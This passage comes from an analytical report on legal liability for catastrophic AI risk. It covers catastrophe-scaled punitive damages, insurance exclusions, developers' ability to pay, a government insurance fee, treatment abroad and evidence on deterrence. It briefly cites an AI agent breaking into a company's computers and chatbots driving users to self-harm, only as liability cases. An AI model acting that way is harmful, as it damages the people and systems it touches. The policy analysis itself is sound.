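Insurers more commonly pay for punitive claims through settlements. TransRe estimates that 95% of claims settle before a verdict, and settlements do not usually separate punitive damages from compensation. The insurer Markel describes a dispute that followed a 2014 crash between a Walmart truck and a vehicle carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan. Walmart settled with Morgan, and court documents indicated a sum above $90 million. Walmart's insurers refused to reimburse it, arguing that it had overpaid to avoid a punitive verdict that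 it would have had to pay itself. That dispute also settled, so no court ruled on the insurers' argument.

An AI developer would have a much stronger motive to do the same. If it faced a $3.24 billion punitive claim over a $2 million injury, it would gladly settle for $50 million of its insurer's money, but the insurer would value the claim at about $2 million.

### What insurers cover and exclude for AI

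In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, together with larger punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes. This plan needs insurers willing to sell the policies.

Most existing policies don't mention AI. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout reports that brokers expected these policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. Where the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to favour the policyholder. But Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payment for any single claim far below their overall limit.

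Since then, insurers have gained an easy way to exclude smaller AI losses too. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. If the developer's policy had this exclusion, the plaintiff might have to collect even her $2 million in compensation from the developer itself.

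*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". It cites a 2025 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability and strained five more.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) describes specialist insurers and start-ups moving in to fill the gaps. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that market, though he finished the research before joining.

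*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising money outside the insurance industry through catastrophe bonds, which already cover some natural disasters. Investors earn interest on the bonds, but if a specified disaster happens, they lose their money, which goes to pay for the damage. The bonds would make more money available after a large AI disaster, but they would not pay a punitive award for a near-miss.

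### Whether a leading developer could pay

The developer would therefore have to pay a catastrophe-scaled award mostly from its own resources. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The plaintiff's $3.24 billion is about 24 days of revenue, and a company that can finance losses of that size could probably raise it. The $81 billion for all the plaintiffs is more than 19 months of revenue, and OpenAI has no profits to pay it with.

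A developer might still be able to raise the money. Investors will cover a debt if they think the business is worth more than it owes. In a December 2025 analysis, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion liability, about the limit of private insurance, but that many start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive it if their investors stayed calm.

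Both companies are much larger now, but $81 billion is four times the amount Trout considered. The developer would also owe the money after withdrawing its system and while facing other lawsuits, so investors would be harder to convince. If the formula used expected compensable harm, the award would be $810 billion, and only a few of the largest technology companies are worth more than that.

A developer's limited ability to pay would cap a near-miss award just as it caps liability for the catastrophe itself. Suppose a developer could raise at most $20 billion. With a 10% chance of a near-miss, it would expect to lose $2 billion, whether the award was $81 billion or $810 billion. If it halved the chance of extinction, the smaller award would fall to $41 billion, but the developer would save nothing because it still could not pay the full amount. It would save money only if it cut the chance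 of extinction by more than three-quarters.

It would still be far better than compensation alone. Under ordinary liability, this developer would lose its $20 billion only if the disaster that kills a million people happened. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000, so its expected loss is $2 million. The award raises that expected loss a thousandfold, to $2 billion, though not to the formula's target of $81 billion.

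The ceiling also helps weaker companies, because Alphabet would pay the full award while a start-up would pay only what it had. A rich company could exploit this by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money, so a statute would have to make parent companies liable for such awards. In bankruptcy, ordinary creditors could take even the $20 billion before any of it went toward the award.

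### What an insurer of the award would care about

Allowing insurance everywhere would increase the amount plaintiffs could collect, up to $40 billion if the developer bought another $20 billion of cover. Weil would prefer the insurer to pay only after the developer's own assets have run out, so that the developer still has something to lose. An insurer facing a 10% chance of paying $20 billion would charge a premium of at least $2 billion, which the developer would owe even if nothing went wrong.

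But this insurer would be pricing the risk of a near-miss rather than the risk of extinction. It would lose $20 billion after a near-miss whether the award was $41 billion or $81 billion, so it would gain nothing if the developer halved the chance of extinction. It would save $1.8 billion on average, however, if the developer cut the probability of a near-miss from 10% to 1%. Its inspectors would therefore have a reason to push the developer to suppress the warnings.

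An insurer that covered the catastrophe itself would have a reason to prevent it. Trout (2025) examines when this makes companies safer overall. Insurance normally makes a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. It can still reduce harm if other pressures were already making the company careless and the insurer counteracts them, for example by inspecting the company or charging more for risky behaviour. Trout expects much more benefit for catastrophes that harm outsiders than for ordinary product failures, where the benefit is small because a developer that sells faulty products loses customers anyway.

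Trout now gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research benefits competitors than to developers' inability to pay. This surprised him, because he had argued in 2024 that inability to pay was the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. That is only an intuition, but if he is right, an $81 billion award might not change a developer's behavior much even if the developer could pay it.

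He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer or a mutual that they own together. They could not use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. His model is nuclear power, where insurers pool their resources and inspect the plants. His 2024 paper on catastrophic losses also describes how the nuclear industry's own safety institute got a utility's two top executives removed by showing the utility's board and the regulator the warnings that the executives had ignored.

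That paper proposes strict liability for events that cause "or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Near-misses would count, but developers would owe compensation only for actual harm, up to a cap. Trout suspects that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. Private insurers could not cover anywhere near that amount, so he has a separate proposal for the losses they can't cover.

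### A government insurer that charges in advance

Trout would make his fee on training runs part of an AI Disaster Insurance Program, with the government as insurer of last resort, as it already is for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Since a government cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a disaster, he argues, it already bears much of this risk without charging for it. The program would work in five steps:

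1. An agency estimates the cost of each kind of disaster.
2. Experts, most of them independent of the industry, estimate how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. The survey is repeated at regular intervals, perhaps every year.
3. The agency uses the answers to set each developer's fee. It can leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee, so that the developer gains nothing by understating the risk. Heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers discourage developers from colluding.
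4. Any developer above a threshold of computing power pays the fee for each training run.
5. The government spends some of the money on safety research, adding more to projects that several developers support.

Trout would use a formula called quadratic financing for the last step. It adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. If four developers gave a project $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million of public money. If one developer gave the full $4 million, the government would add nothing.

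The table compares the fee with Weil's award, using the worked example and a 10% chance of a near-miss.

| Step | Catastrophe-scaled award | Government insurance fee |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the developer pay | A near-miss that injures someone who sues | A large training run |
| Who estimates the probability | A jury, after hearing experts | A regular survey of experts |
| What the developer owes | $81 billion or $810 billion after a near-miss | $81 billion before training |
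| What happens if it has only $20 billion | It goes ahead and expects to pay $2 billion | It cannot start |
| Who receives the money | The plaintiffs, perhaps with a share for the state | The government, partly for safety research |
| Main legal obstacle | Limits on punitive damages | Passing an act of Congress |

The award and the fee differ most when the developer cannot pay. An award too large to collect comes after the developer has taken the risk, whereas a fee it cannot afford stops the training run. Rational investors would provide the $81 billion only if they expected the system to earn more than that. For extinction, the program could compensate nobody, and Trout accepts that the fee would be a tax on the risk the developer imposes on others.

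The same feature makes mistakes more serious. If the survey put the chance of extinction ten times too high, the fee would be about $801 billion, and nobody could train a large model until the next survey. Juries would also make errors, but those errors would vary from jury to jury.

The fee might also fail to reward safety. Trout criticises the old nuclear program because it based fees on each plant's maximum power, so operators could reduce them only by building smaller plants. A fee based only on computing power would have the same flaw, because a developer could reduce it by training a smaller model but not by training a safer one. To set an individual fee, the experts would have to judge a system that did not yet exist. Developers would also still have a motive to hide near-misses, since experts who heard about one would probably give higher estimates in the next survey.

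Trout prefers the fee partly because he thinks suitable near-misses may be hard to find and awards would send developers an unclear signal. Congress could use both if courts deducted the fee from any later award. Suppose a developer paid a fee of $1.8 billion, the survey's estimate of expected harm, and a jury later estimated that harm at $81 billion. The developer would owe the remaining $79.2 billion, and if it had only $20 billion, most of the award would again go unpaid.

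## Using the remedy outside the United States

No country outside the United States makes a company pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil told AXRP that his ideal rule would be the same everywhere, but that scholars in each legal system would have to work out how to reach it. Negligence law is broadly similar across English-speaking countries, but their rules on punitive damages differ much more.

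### England

English juries have awarded punitive damages, usually called exemplary damages, since 1763, when government agents searched the politician John Wilkes's house under an unlawful warrant. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, cut them back. Douglas Rookes had lost his job at the airline BOAC after he left his union and its members threatened to strike. He won on liability, but the Lords ordered a new trial on the amount. Lord Devlin thought that punishment logically belonged to criminal law, and kept exemplary damages for only three kinds of case:

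- servants of the government acted oppressively, arbitrarily or unconstitutionally
- the defendant calculated that the wrong would earn more than the compensation it might have to pay
- a statute expressly allows them

Later judges added a fourth requirement, that someone must have won exemplary damages for the same type of tort before 1964. The Lords removed it in *Kuddus v Chief Constable of Leicestershire Constabulary* (2001), where a police constable had forged a man's signature to withdraw his complaint of theft. They kept the three categories, though Lord Nicholls saw no obvious reason why a profit motive should count when malice did not. *Punitive Damages: A View from England*, a conference paper from about 2003, predicted that the courts would soon drop the profit requirement, but they have not.

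A near-miss plaintiff suing a private developer would therefore have to prove that the developer calculated it would profit from its conduct. A company that released a dangerous system because it knew its victims could never collect the full loss would come close to meeting this test, but one that honestly underestimated the danger would not have made that calculation. Even if the plaintiff succeeded, the award would be small. In 1997 the Court of Appeal set a maximum of £50,000 in police cases. Lord Devlin also wanted judges to consider the defendant's means, which Weil's formula leaves out.

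The category for oppressive government conduct could in theory cover the AI Security Institute's own tests, but a badly supervised test is unlikely to count as oppression. Scotland does not allow punitive damages at all.

Parliament could add near-misses by statute, which would fit the third category and leave the other two unchanged. The government does not seem to be planning this. The Law Commission, an official law reform body, recommended in 1997 that courts award punitive damages for any tort committed with deliberate and outrageous disregard of the plaintiff's rights, but Parliament did not act. In its *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, the Commission proposes to treat AI systems as products, presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, and provide a new framework for psychiatric harm. None of its key proposals concerns punitive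 damages.

### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canadian law is more open to Weil's argument. Daphne Whiten's house burned down, and her insurer accused her family of arson against the advice of its own adjuster and experts. It maintained the accusation for over two years and through an eight-week trial. The jury awarded her about C$345,000 in compensation and C$1 million in punitive damages. An appeal court cut the punitive damages to C$100,000. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance Co.* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the C$1 million, though the judges would not have awarded that much themselves.

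The court rejected both Lord Devlin's categories and any fixed ratio to compensation. The award must be proportionate to factors including the defendant's blame, the need for deterrence, the profit from the wrong and any other penalties for the same conduct. It must also be the lowest sum that would serve its purpose. A ratio of 1,620 to 1 would not automatically fail this test. If the purpose is to make a developer take seriously a risk to everyone, Weil could argue that the lowest sum that works is the full expected harm.

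But the court also says awards should be proportionate to the harm or potential harm "directed specifically at the plaintiff". In the worked example, the plaintiff's own share of the catastrophic risk is worth $10.13. Canadian judges should also tell jurors that moderate awards are generally enough, according to the passage of the ruling reproduced by the BC Wrongful Death Law Reform Society. Jurors should not hear specific figures unless both sides' lawyers agree on a range, so her jurors would probably never hear the sum she wanted.

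Australia's High Court refused to follow *Rookes* in 1966. It allows exemplary damages for conscious wrongdoing that shows contempt for another person's rights, and the award need not be proportionate to the loss. In *XL Petroleum v Caltex* (1985), where an oil company had sabotaged a rival's petrol tanks, the court left in place A$150,000 of exemplary damages on about A$5,500 of compensation, a ratio of about 27 to 1.

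Statutes have since barred exemplary damages in most injury cases. New South Wales bars them for personal injury caused by negligence. Queensland bars them for personal injury unless the defendant meant to injure or committed a sexual assault, and the Northern Territory bars them for personal injury altogether. Federal law excludes them from claims for death or injury under the national product safety rules. Oddly, a person whom a chatbot drove to self-harm would therefore usually have no claim to exemplary damages, while a company whose computers an AI agent broke into might still have one. The company would need to prove conscious wrongdoing by the developer, which is as hard as proving recklessness in California.

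New Zealand came closest to dropping the requirement of conscious recklessness. Its accident compensation scheme bars most suits for compensation over personal injuries but leaves exemplary damages available. In *A v Bottrill* (2002), a case about a doctor who had grossly misread cervical smears, the Privy Council in London held that exemplary damages did not always require conscious recklessness. New Zealand's Supreme Court restored the requirement in 2010.

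### The compensation ceiling in Europe

In most of continental Europe, the aim of damages is to put the victim back where she would have been without the wrong. Lawyers there have traditionally treated full compensation as a maximum as well as a minimum, because anything more enriches the victim without a reason and punishes the defendant without the protections of a criminal trial. A 2014 EU directive likewise forbids overcompensation through punitive or multiple damages in competition cases.

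The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps that ceiling but makes compensation easier to win. According to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but excludes free open-source software supplied non-commercially.

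A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That would help claimants in cases involving a model whose behaviour even its developer cannot explain. However, a developer can usually escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

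The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data used only for work. The family in a chatbot suicide could therefore claim under it, but Hugging Face could not have claimed for the July break-in. The plaintiff in the worked example could recover her $2 million but none of the $81 billion.

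Europe's nearest substitute for punitive damages is a fine. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission doesn't need an injured claimant, so it could fine a company over an incident that harmed nobody, but only if the company had broken a rule. The maximum also depends on the company's revenue, not on how dangerous its model is.

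### China and India

China's Civil Code allows punitive damages only where a statute provides for them, as Article 1207 does for defective products. A victim can claim them if a maker or seller knew the product was defective and sold it anyway, and the product caused death or serious injury. She can also claim them if the company failed to take effective steps, such as a recall, after discovering the defect. For consumers, a separate law limits the punitive part to twice the loss, which would be $4 million for the plaintiff in the worked example.

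The duty to act after release suits AI well, because developers often learn about dangerous behaviour only once people are using a model. It is less clear whether a model used online counts as a product, though the consumer law also covers services. Neither law would let a court make a developer pay for harm the defect did not cause.

India has the closest existing analogue to scaling damages by danger. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas leaked from a Delhi plant owned by the company Shriram. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court of India held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident, even if it took every precaution or the accident was an act of God or a third party's fault. The court added that, to act as a deterrent, compensation should rise with the size and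 capacity of the enterprise.

Indian law already contains much of what Weil wants from American courts. If an Indian court classified the training of advanced AI as hazardous, a plaintiff would not have to prove malice to recover more than her loss.

The Indian rule bases awards on the defendant's size, which does not suit Weil's purpose. If two developers each imposed $81 billion of expected harm and one were ten times larger, the larger one would owe much more. It would also save nothing by making its system safer unless that prevented the accident. Polinsky and Shavell's objection to larger awards against richer companies applies directly. Awards based on size are at least ones the defendant can pay, whereas awards under Weil's formula often would not be.

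The rule's authority has also been uncertain. When India's Supreme Court reviewed the $470 million Bhopal settlement in 1991, its chief justice doubted that the rule was binding, because the *Mehta* court had left the victims to bring their own suits. In 1996 two of the court's judges held that it was binding and applied it to companies that had polluted a village in Rajasthan. Parliament separately addressed the inability to pay with a 1991 law that requires businesses handling hazardous substances to buy insurance.

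### Enforcing an American award abroad

If a developer's assets are in another country, an American plaintiff who wins must ask that country's courts to enforce the judgment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the restrictive standard in 1992, in a case involving a dual American and German citizen who had been convicted of sex crimes in California and moved to Germany to avoid prison (Quimbee, *Re the Enforcement of a U.S. Judgment*). His victim had won a civil judgment against him. The German court enforced the compensation of about $350,000 but refused to enforce the $400,000 of punitive damages, reasoning that punishment was for the state to impose through criminal courts.

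In a chapter on that ruling, Ungerer writes that developments before and after it may have weakened German law's insistence on compensation alone, which exposes German courts to a charge of hypocrisy. The refusal is still the leading decision.

The Italian company Axo Sport owed the American firm Nosa more than $1.5 million under three American judgments and argued that the sum was punitive, according to Franceschina (2017). In 2017 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, enforced the judgments and used the case to declare that punitive damages are not inherently contrary to Italian law. According to Quarta (2017), in *Corte di Cassazione, Sezioni Unite, 5 luglio 2017, n. 16601*, Italian courts can enforce a foreign punitive award only if the foreign law defines when courts can award such damages, makes the awards predictable and limits the amount.

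A catastrophe-scaled award that a state court created without a statute would probably fail all three conditions. A statute defining near-misses could meet the first, and publishing a risk estimate for each system before release would help with the second. The third is harder to meet because Weil's formula has no maximum. A cap like Florida's would reduce the $3.24 billion award to $6 million, though the capped award might be easier to collect in Milan.

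French courts also accept punitive damages in principle but refuse disproportionate ones. In 2010 France's highest civil court declined to enforce a California judgment that ordered a boat builder to pay about $1.4 million in compensation and $1.46 million in punitive damages. That ratio of about 1 to 1 would satisfy the strictest American test.

In Britain, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 bars courts from enforcing foreign judgments reached by multiplying compensation, and English judges have read the ban as covering the original compensation too. If an American statute expressed Weil's award as a multiple of the plaintiff's loss, she might be unable to collect even the $2 million in compensation there. Calculating the two sums separately would be safer. Canadian courts are more open to punitive awards, and in *Beals v. Saldanha* (2003) the Supreme Court of Canada enforced a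 Florida judgment that included one.

A treaty could make these rules more uniform. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) generally requires member countries to enforce one another's civil judgments, but Article 10 lets a court refuse any part of an award that does not "compensate a party for actual loss or harm suffered". Calling the award a price for risk might help under the American constitutional cases, but it would make no difference here, because the article applies to non-compensatory damages whatever their name. The plaintiff could still collect her $2 million, since the court could refuse only the excess.

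The convention binds the EU (apart from Denmark), Britain and several other countries. The United States signed it in March 2022 but has not ratified it, according to HCCH, so foreign courts still apply their own rules to American judgments. Ratification would make compensation easier to collect abroad but would do little to help collect punitive damages. Article 15 lets countries enforce more than the treaty requires, so Italy could keep its more generous rule.

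### Developers with assets abroad

Foreign courts' refusal to enforce punitive damages matters for a US-based developer only once its American assets run out, but awards this large would soon exhaust them. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, of which $8 billion is in Germany. The plaintiffs could collect $12 billion in the United States and $50 million in compensatory damages in Germany. With a 10% chance of a near-miss, the refusal reduces the developer's expected loss from $2 billion to about $1.2 billion.

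Moving money into a foreign subsidiary would not be enough to put it out of a court's reach. The American parent would still own the subsidiary's shares, and a court with authority over the parent could order it to hand them over or bring the money back. Managers who defied the order would risk contempt of court. Moving the parent company abroad would be more effective, but it would be expensive for a firm whose staff, customers and data centres are mostly in the United States.

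The rules protect foreign developers much better than American ones. Mistral is based in Paris, and the companies behind the best open-weight models are Chinese. Under 2021 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, Chinese judges may refuse to enforce the part of a foreign award that greatly exceeds the actual loss. A near-miss verdict against such a company would be worth roughly the assets it keeps in the United States, plus whatever compensation its home courts would enforce. American developers could fairly complain that they alone faced full punitive damages for a risk that any developer might impose on the whole world.

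Congress could require any company that sells advanced AI to American customers to hold insurance or post a bond in the United States. Plaintiffs could then collect up to the amount of the insurance or bond without a foreign court's help. The requirement would not apply to a developer that releases its model's weights for free and does no business in the United States.

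## Checking whether punitive damages change what companies do

Weil's remedy would work only if companies took more care when they expected to pay more in damages. American courts have awarded punitive damages for over two centuries, but researchers have little direct evidence that the awards make companies safer.

To test whether punitive damages change what companies do, a researcher would need to find companies whose exposure to such damages changed for reasons unrelated to safety, then see whether their precautions changed too. Companies rarely publish what they spend on precautions, so most studies count accidents instead. States that restrict punitive damages also differ from other states in industry, income and insurance law. A large award usually brings bad publicity, worried customers and attention from regulators, any of which might explain an improvement. OpenAI says it strengthened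 its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but outsiders can't tell how much fear of lawsuits contributed.

### How often courts award them

The best national figures are from 2005. *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011) estimates that state courts awarded punitive damages in 700 of the roughly 14,400 tort and contract trials that plaintiffs won that year, about 5%. The median award was $64,000, and 13% were $1 million or more. Courts awarded punitive damages in almost a third of the cases that plaintiffs won over deliberate wrongs such as assault, but in 1% or less of those over car accidents, medical malpractice and unsafe premises. Most AI near-misses would be accidents, where companies have the least experience of punitive damages.

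These figures cover few disputes because only about 3% of civil cases in the courts surveyed went to trial. Nobody recorded how much of each settlement reflected fear of a punitive award. Litigants filed post-trial motions in 47% of the cases with punitive damages, compared with about 30% of all the trials that plaintiffs won, and appealed in 29%, compared with about 17%.

*Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, found no increase in the level of punitive awards across surveys from 1992, 1996 and 2001. More recent counts mix punitive damages with compensation. Insurance Journal's *Nuclear Verdicts Go Boom, Increase 40.7% in 2025* (2026) reports that a communications firm counted nearly 200 verdicts of at least $10 million against companies in 2025, worth about $25.6 billion, including four over $1 billion. Haynes Boone's *The Escalation of Nuclear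 Verdicts and Actions to Curb Them* (2025) summarises a study in which 74% of such verdicts consisted entirely of compensation. Companies are facing more very large verdicts, but most of the money may be compensation rather than punishment.

### Comparing states with and without them

Viscusi ran the most direct test as part of his case for abolishing punitive damages in corporate safety suits. He compared the four states he classed as not allowing them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the other 46 and the District of Columbia. If punitive damages deter, the four states should have been more dangerous, but they were not.

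| Measure | Four states without punitive damages | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, 1988–1992 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Industrial facilities reporting cuts in toxic discharges | 36% | 36% |
| Deaths from medical mishaps per 100,000 people | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All accidental deaths per 100,000 people | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| Insurance premiums per resident | $988 | $1,002 |

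None of these differences was statistically significant. One difference not in the table was, but it was the opposite of what deterrence would predict. The four states without punitive damages had cut their toxic discharges into surface water by more than the others. Viscusi still found no deterrent effect after adjusting for differences such as income and industry mix.

The test was not very sensitive, however. Chemical accidents were a third more common in the states with punitive damages, and even a gap that large could have been due to chance, so the test could easily have missed a deterrent effect of similar size.

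Two law professors replied to Viscusi in the same journal. Luban (1998), in *A Flawed Case Against Punitive Damages*, listed thirteen errors and rejected the premise that punitive damages are worthwhile only if they deter, because he thinks retribution matters just as much. He also suggested that national companies do not vary their safety practices from state to state. If so, people in Nebraska benefit from the deterrent effect of jury awards in other states, and comparing states will not show that benefit.

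Viscusi (1998), in *Why There is No Defense of Punitive Damages*, answered that he had left out nationally marketed products such as cars for this reason. Chemical spills and botched operations are local, and safety does respond to other state policies. By his account, differences in workers' compensation cut the rate of deaths at work by about a third. That is a fair answer for chemical plants, but it would not work for AI. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so we could learn almost nothing about liability for it by comparing states.

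Eisenberg (1998), in *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Punitive Damages*, and Luban both relied on Eisenberg's earlier research to argue that awards are predictable. Viscusi replied that Eisenberg's statistical model explained only 12% of the variation in whether a court awarded punitive damages. Its most influential inputs were broad categories of case. Another input was the size of the compensation, which a company learns only after the accident. A company could not use the model to work out which of its safety decisions was likely to lead to an award. This is a strong objection, and also the best argument for a formula like Weil's, which would tie the award to a risk the company can reduce beforehand.

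Other comparisons also provide little evidence that punitive damages make companies safer. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found in 2007 that states which raised the standard of proof for punitive damages had fewer accidental deaths, possibly because liability raises the price of things that keep people safe, such as medicines. McMichael and Viscusi found in *The Punitive Damages Calculus* (2017) that state caps reduce the size of punitive awards but not how often courts make them. They studied verdicts rather than accidents, so they could not tell whether companies in states with caps became less careful.

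### Share prices and reputation

Karpoff and Lott (1999), in *On the Determinants and Importance of Punitive Damage Awards*, used share prices to gauge how investors reacted to punitive damages suits. For the 1998 working-paper version, they collected 1,979 suits from 1985 to 1996 in which plaintiffs sought punitive damages from publicly traded companies, and found press coverage and share prices for 351. The company's shares fell by an average of 0.45% over the two days around the first press report, and by 0.62% when that report was of a verdict for the plaintiff.

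Among the companies that lost at trial, the median fall in market value was $8.5 million, while the median award, including compensation, was $6.9 million. Karpoff and Lott attribute the gap to lost reputation. If investors had already put the chance of losing at 50%, the $8.5 million fall would reflect only half of the full cost, which would be $17 million. About $10.1 million of that would be reputational, more than the award. Karpoff and Lott describe such figures as rough, and comparing medians is a crude method.

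Falling share prices show that investors expect these suits to cost money, which must be true for the awards to deter, but nobody has shown that managers respond by spending more on safety. Karpoff and Lott also doubt that most punitive awards are useful. They argue that a company already has a reason to keep its promises to customers, because it wants to sell to them again. They see a role for extra penalties when the harm falls on third parties, who would be most of the victims of an AI catastrophe.

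Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear reputational harm from lawsuits more than the payments. Ramakrishnan also cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds in which private suits helped to start car recalls, because plaintiffs' lawyers uncovered defects that regulators then acted on. If liability usually works this way, an $18 million award after a trial that exposed a developer's recklessness might have much of the effect of a $3.24 billion one. Weil's rule would weaken this effect somewhat, since a plaintiff who need not prove recklessness has less reason to look for evidence of it. The plaintiff would still want the developer's internal risk estimates, because the award would depend on them.

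### What a null result leaves open

Viscusi accepts that no statistical test can prove an effect is zero, but his results make it hard to argue that punitive damages, as juries awarded them in the 1980s and 1990s, made companies much safer. The results are poor evidence about awards larger than anyone has collected. The $3.24 billion in the worked example is about 50,000 times the 2005 median award of $64,000, so a company that ignores the median award will still notice one that large.

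But supporters of Weil's remedy can't cite the studies either. They have to rely on economic theory and on the assumption that juries would base the award on the risk. Future studies would have to measure precautions, such as how long developers test each model, how closely they monitor their agents and which releases they delay, because researchers could not count catastrophes. Some developers already publish part of this information in their risk reports, which could give a study a baseline if a legislature changed the rule.

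### Discouraging research into risks

Existing punitive damages may make companies less careful in one respect. Ramakrishnan warns that a company whose research could later be used against it has a reason not to test its products and, if it finds a problem, not to investigate further or tell anyone.

Ramakrishnan accepts that the market creates much of this pressure by itself, since bad test results put customers off, and that a company can use careful testing to show reasonable care. But makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also face regulators who can demand information. He sees no comparable regime for AI, though the new California and New York laws on safety documents are a start.

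Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be at best a partial cure, because proof of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. It could also make matters worse, because evidence that the product caused the injury is more damaging to the company when a plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. If criminals use a model on the developer's own servers, its logs may show what they did. If they download the weights, their victims may never be able to prove which model the criminals used. So the riskier kind of release is also harder to sue over. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless, a consideration that strict liability removes.

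This argument is weaker under Weil's formula, because a developer would pay for the risk that a reasonable company would have estimated, whether or not the developer had tested for it. Suppose ten systems seem identical, but one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction and the other nine have none. Without tests, a reasonable estimate for each is 1 in a million, which would add $80 billion to the award after a near-miss. The formula would reward research in this example, because a developer that could identify the dangerous system by testing would owe nothing for extinction risk on the other nine and could keep the tenth off the market.

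Whether punitive damages encourage testing depends on what a jury assumes about a developer that ran no tests. The plaintiff has to prove the risk, so missing records may lead to a low estimate rather than an average one. A statute could instead presume a high risk for any inadequately tested system, so that a developer could lower the estimate only by testing. The hostility to corporate risk analysis that Viscusi found among mock jurors would be harder to change by statute.

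For published weights, though, a catastrophe-scaled award would make things worse by increasing a developer's incentive to make its model untraceable. In the worked example, a developer that does this now avoids paying the plaintiff $2 million, but under Weil's formula it would avoid paying her more than $3.2 billion.

### Strict liability and negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan's other objection concerns companies that could not pay for a disaster. In his example, a developer can release a model in two ways. The safer release has an expected harm of $10 billion (a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm), and the more profitable one has an expected harm of $50 billion (a 1% chance of $5 trillion). The more dangerous release is worthwhile for society only if its extra benefits exceed $40 billion.

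Suppose the developer has $600 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 1% of that, or $6 billion, whichever release it chooses, so even a small extra profit would lead it to choose the dangerous one. Under negligence, its expected loss also depends on how a jury would judge its conduct. If the chance of being found negligent is 60% after the safer release and 90% after the dangerous one, the safer release would save it $1.8 billion on average.

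Suppose there is also a near-miss with a 10% chance of happening under either release, and the formula uses expected compensable harm. The award would be $100 billion after the safer release and $500 billion after the other, and this developer could pay either. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay under each rule. The award rows leave out what the developer might also pay after the disaster itself.

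| Rule | Developer's assets | Safer release | More dangerous release | Saving from the safer release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost to society | – | $10 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Strict liability | $600 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
| Negligence | $600 billion | $3.6 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Catastrophe-scaled award | $600 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
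| Catastrophe-scaled award | $60 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion | $0 |

The award fully corrects the defect for the richer developer, while negligence provides less than 5% of the incentive that society needs. The defect remains for the poorer developer, because either award would take everything it had. A smaller award would work better for that developer. If the formula used actual harm, the awards would be $10 billion and $50 billion. The developer could pay either one, and it would expect to save $4 billion by choosing the safer release.

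Ramakrishnan gives a second example in a footnote, and its numbers favour Weil. A developer with $5 billion could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. It can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster, an advanced one for $50 million, which leaves a 0.5% chance, or a comprehensive one for $200 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance. With expected harm included, the comprehensive programme costs society the least, at $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced one and $2.01 billion for the basic one.

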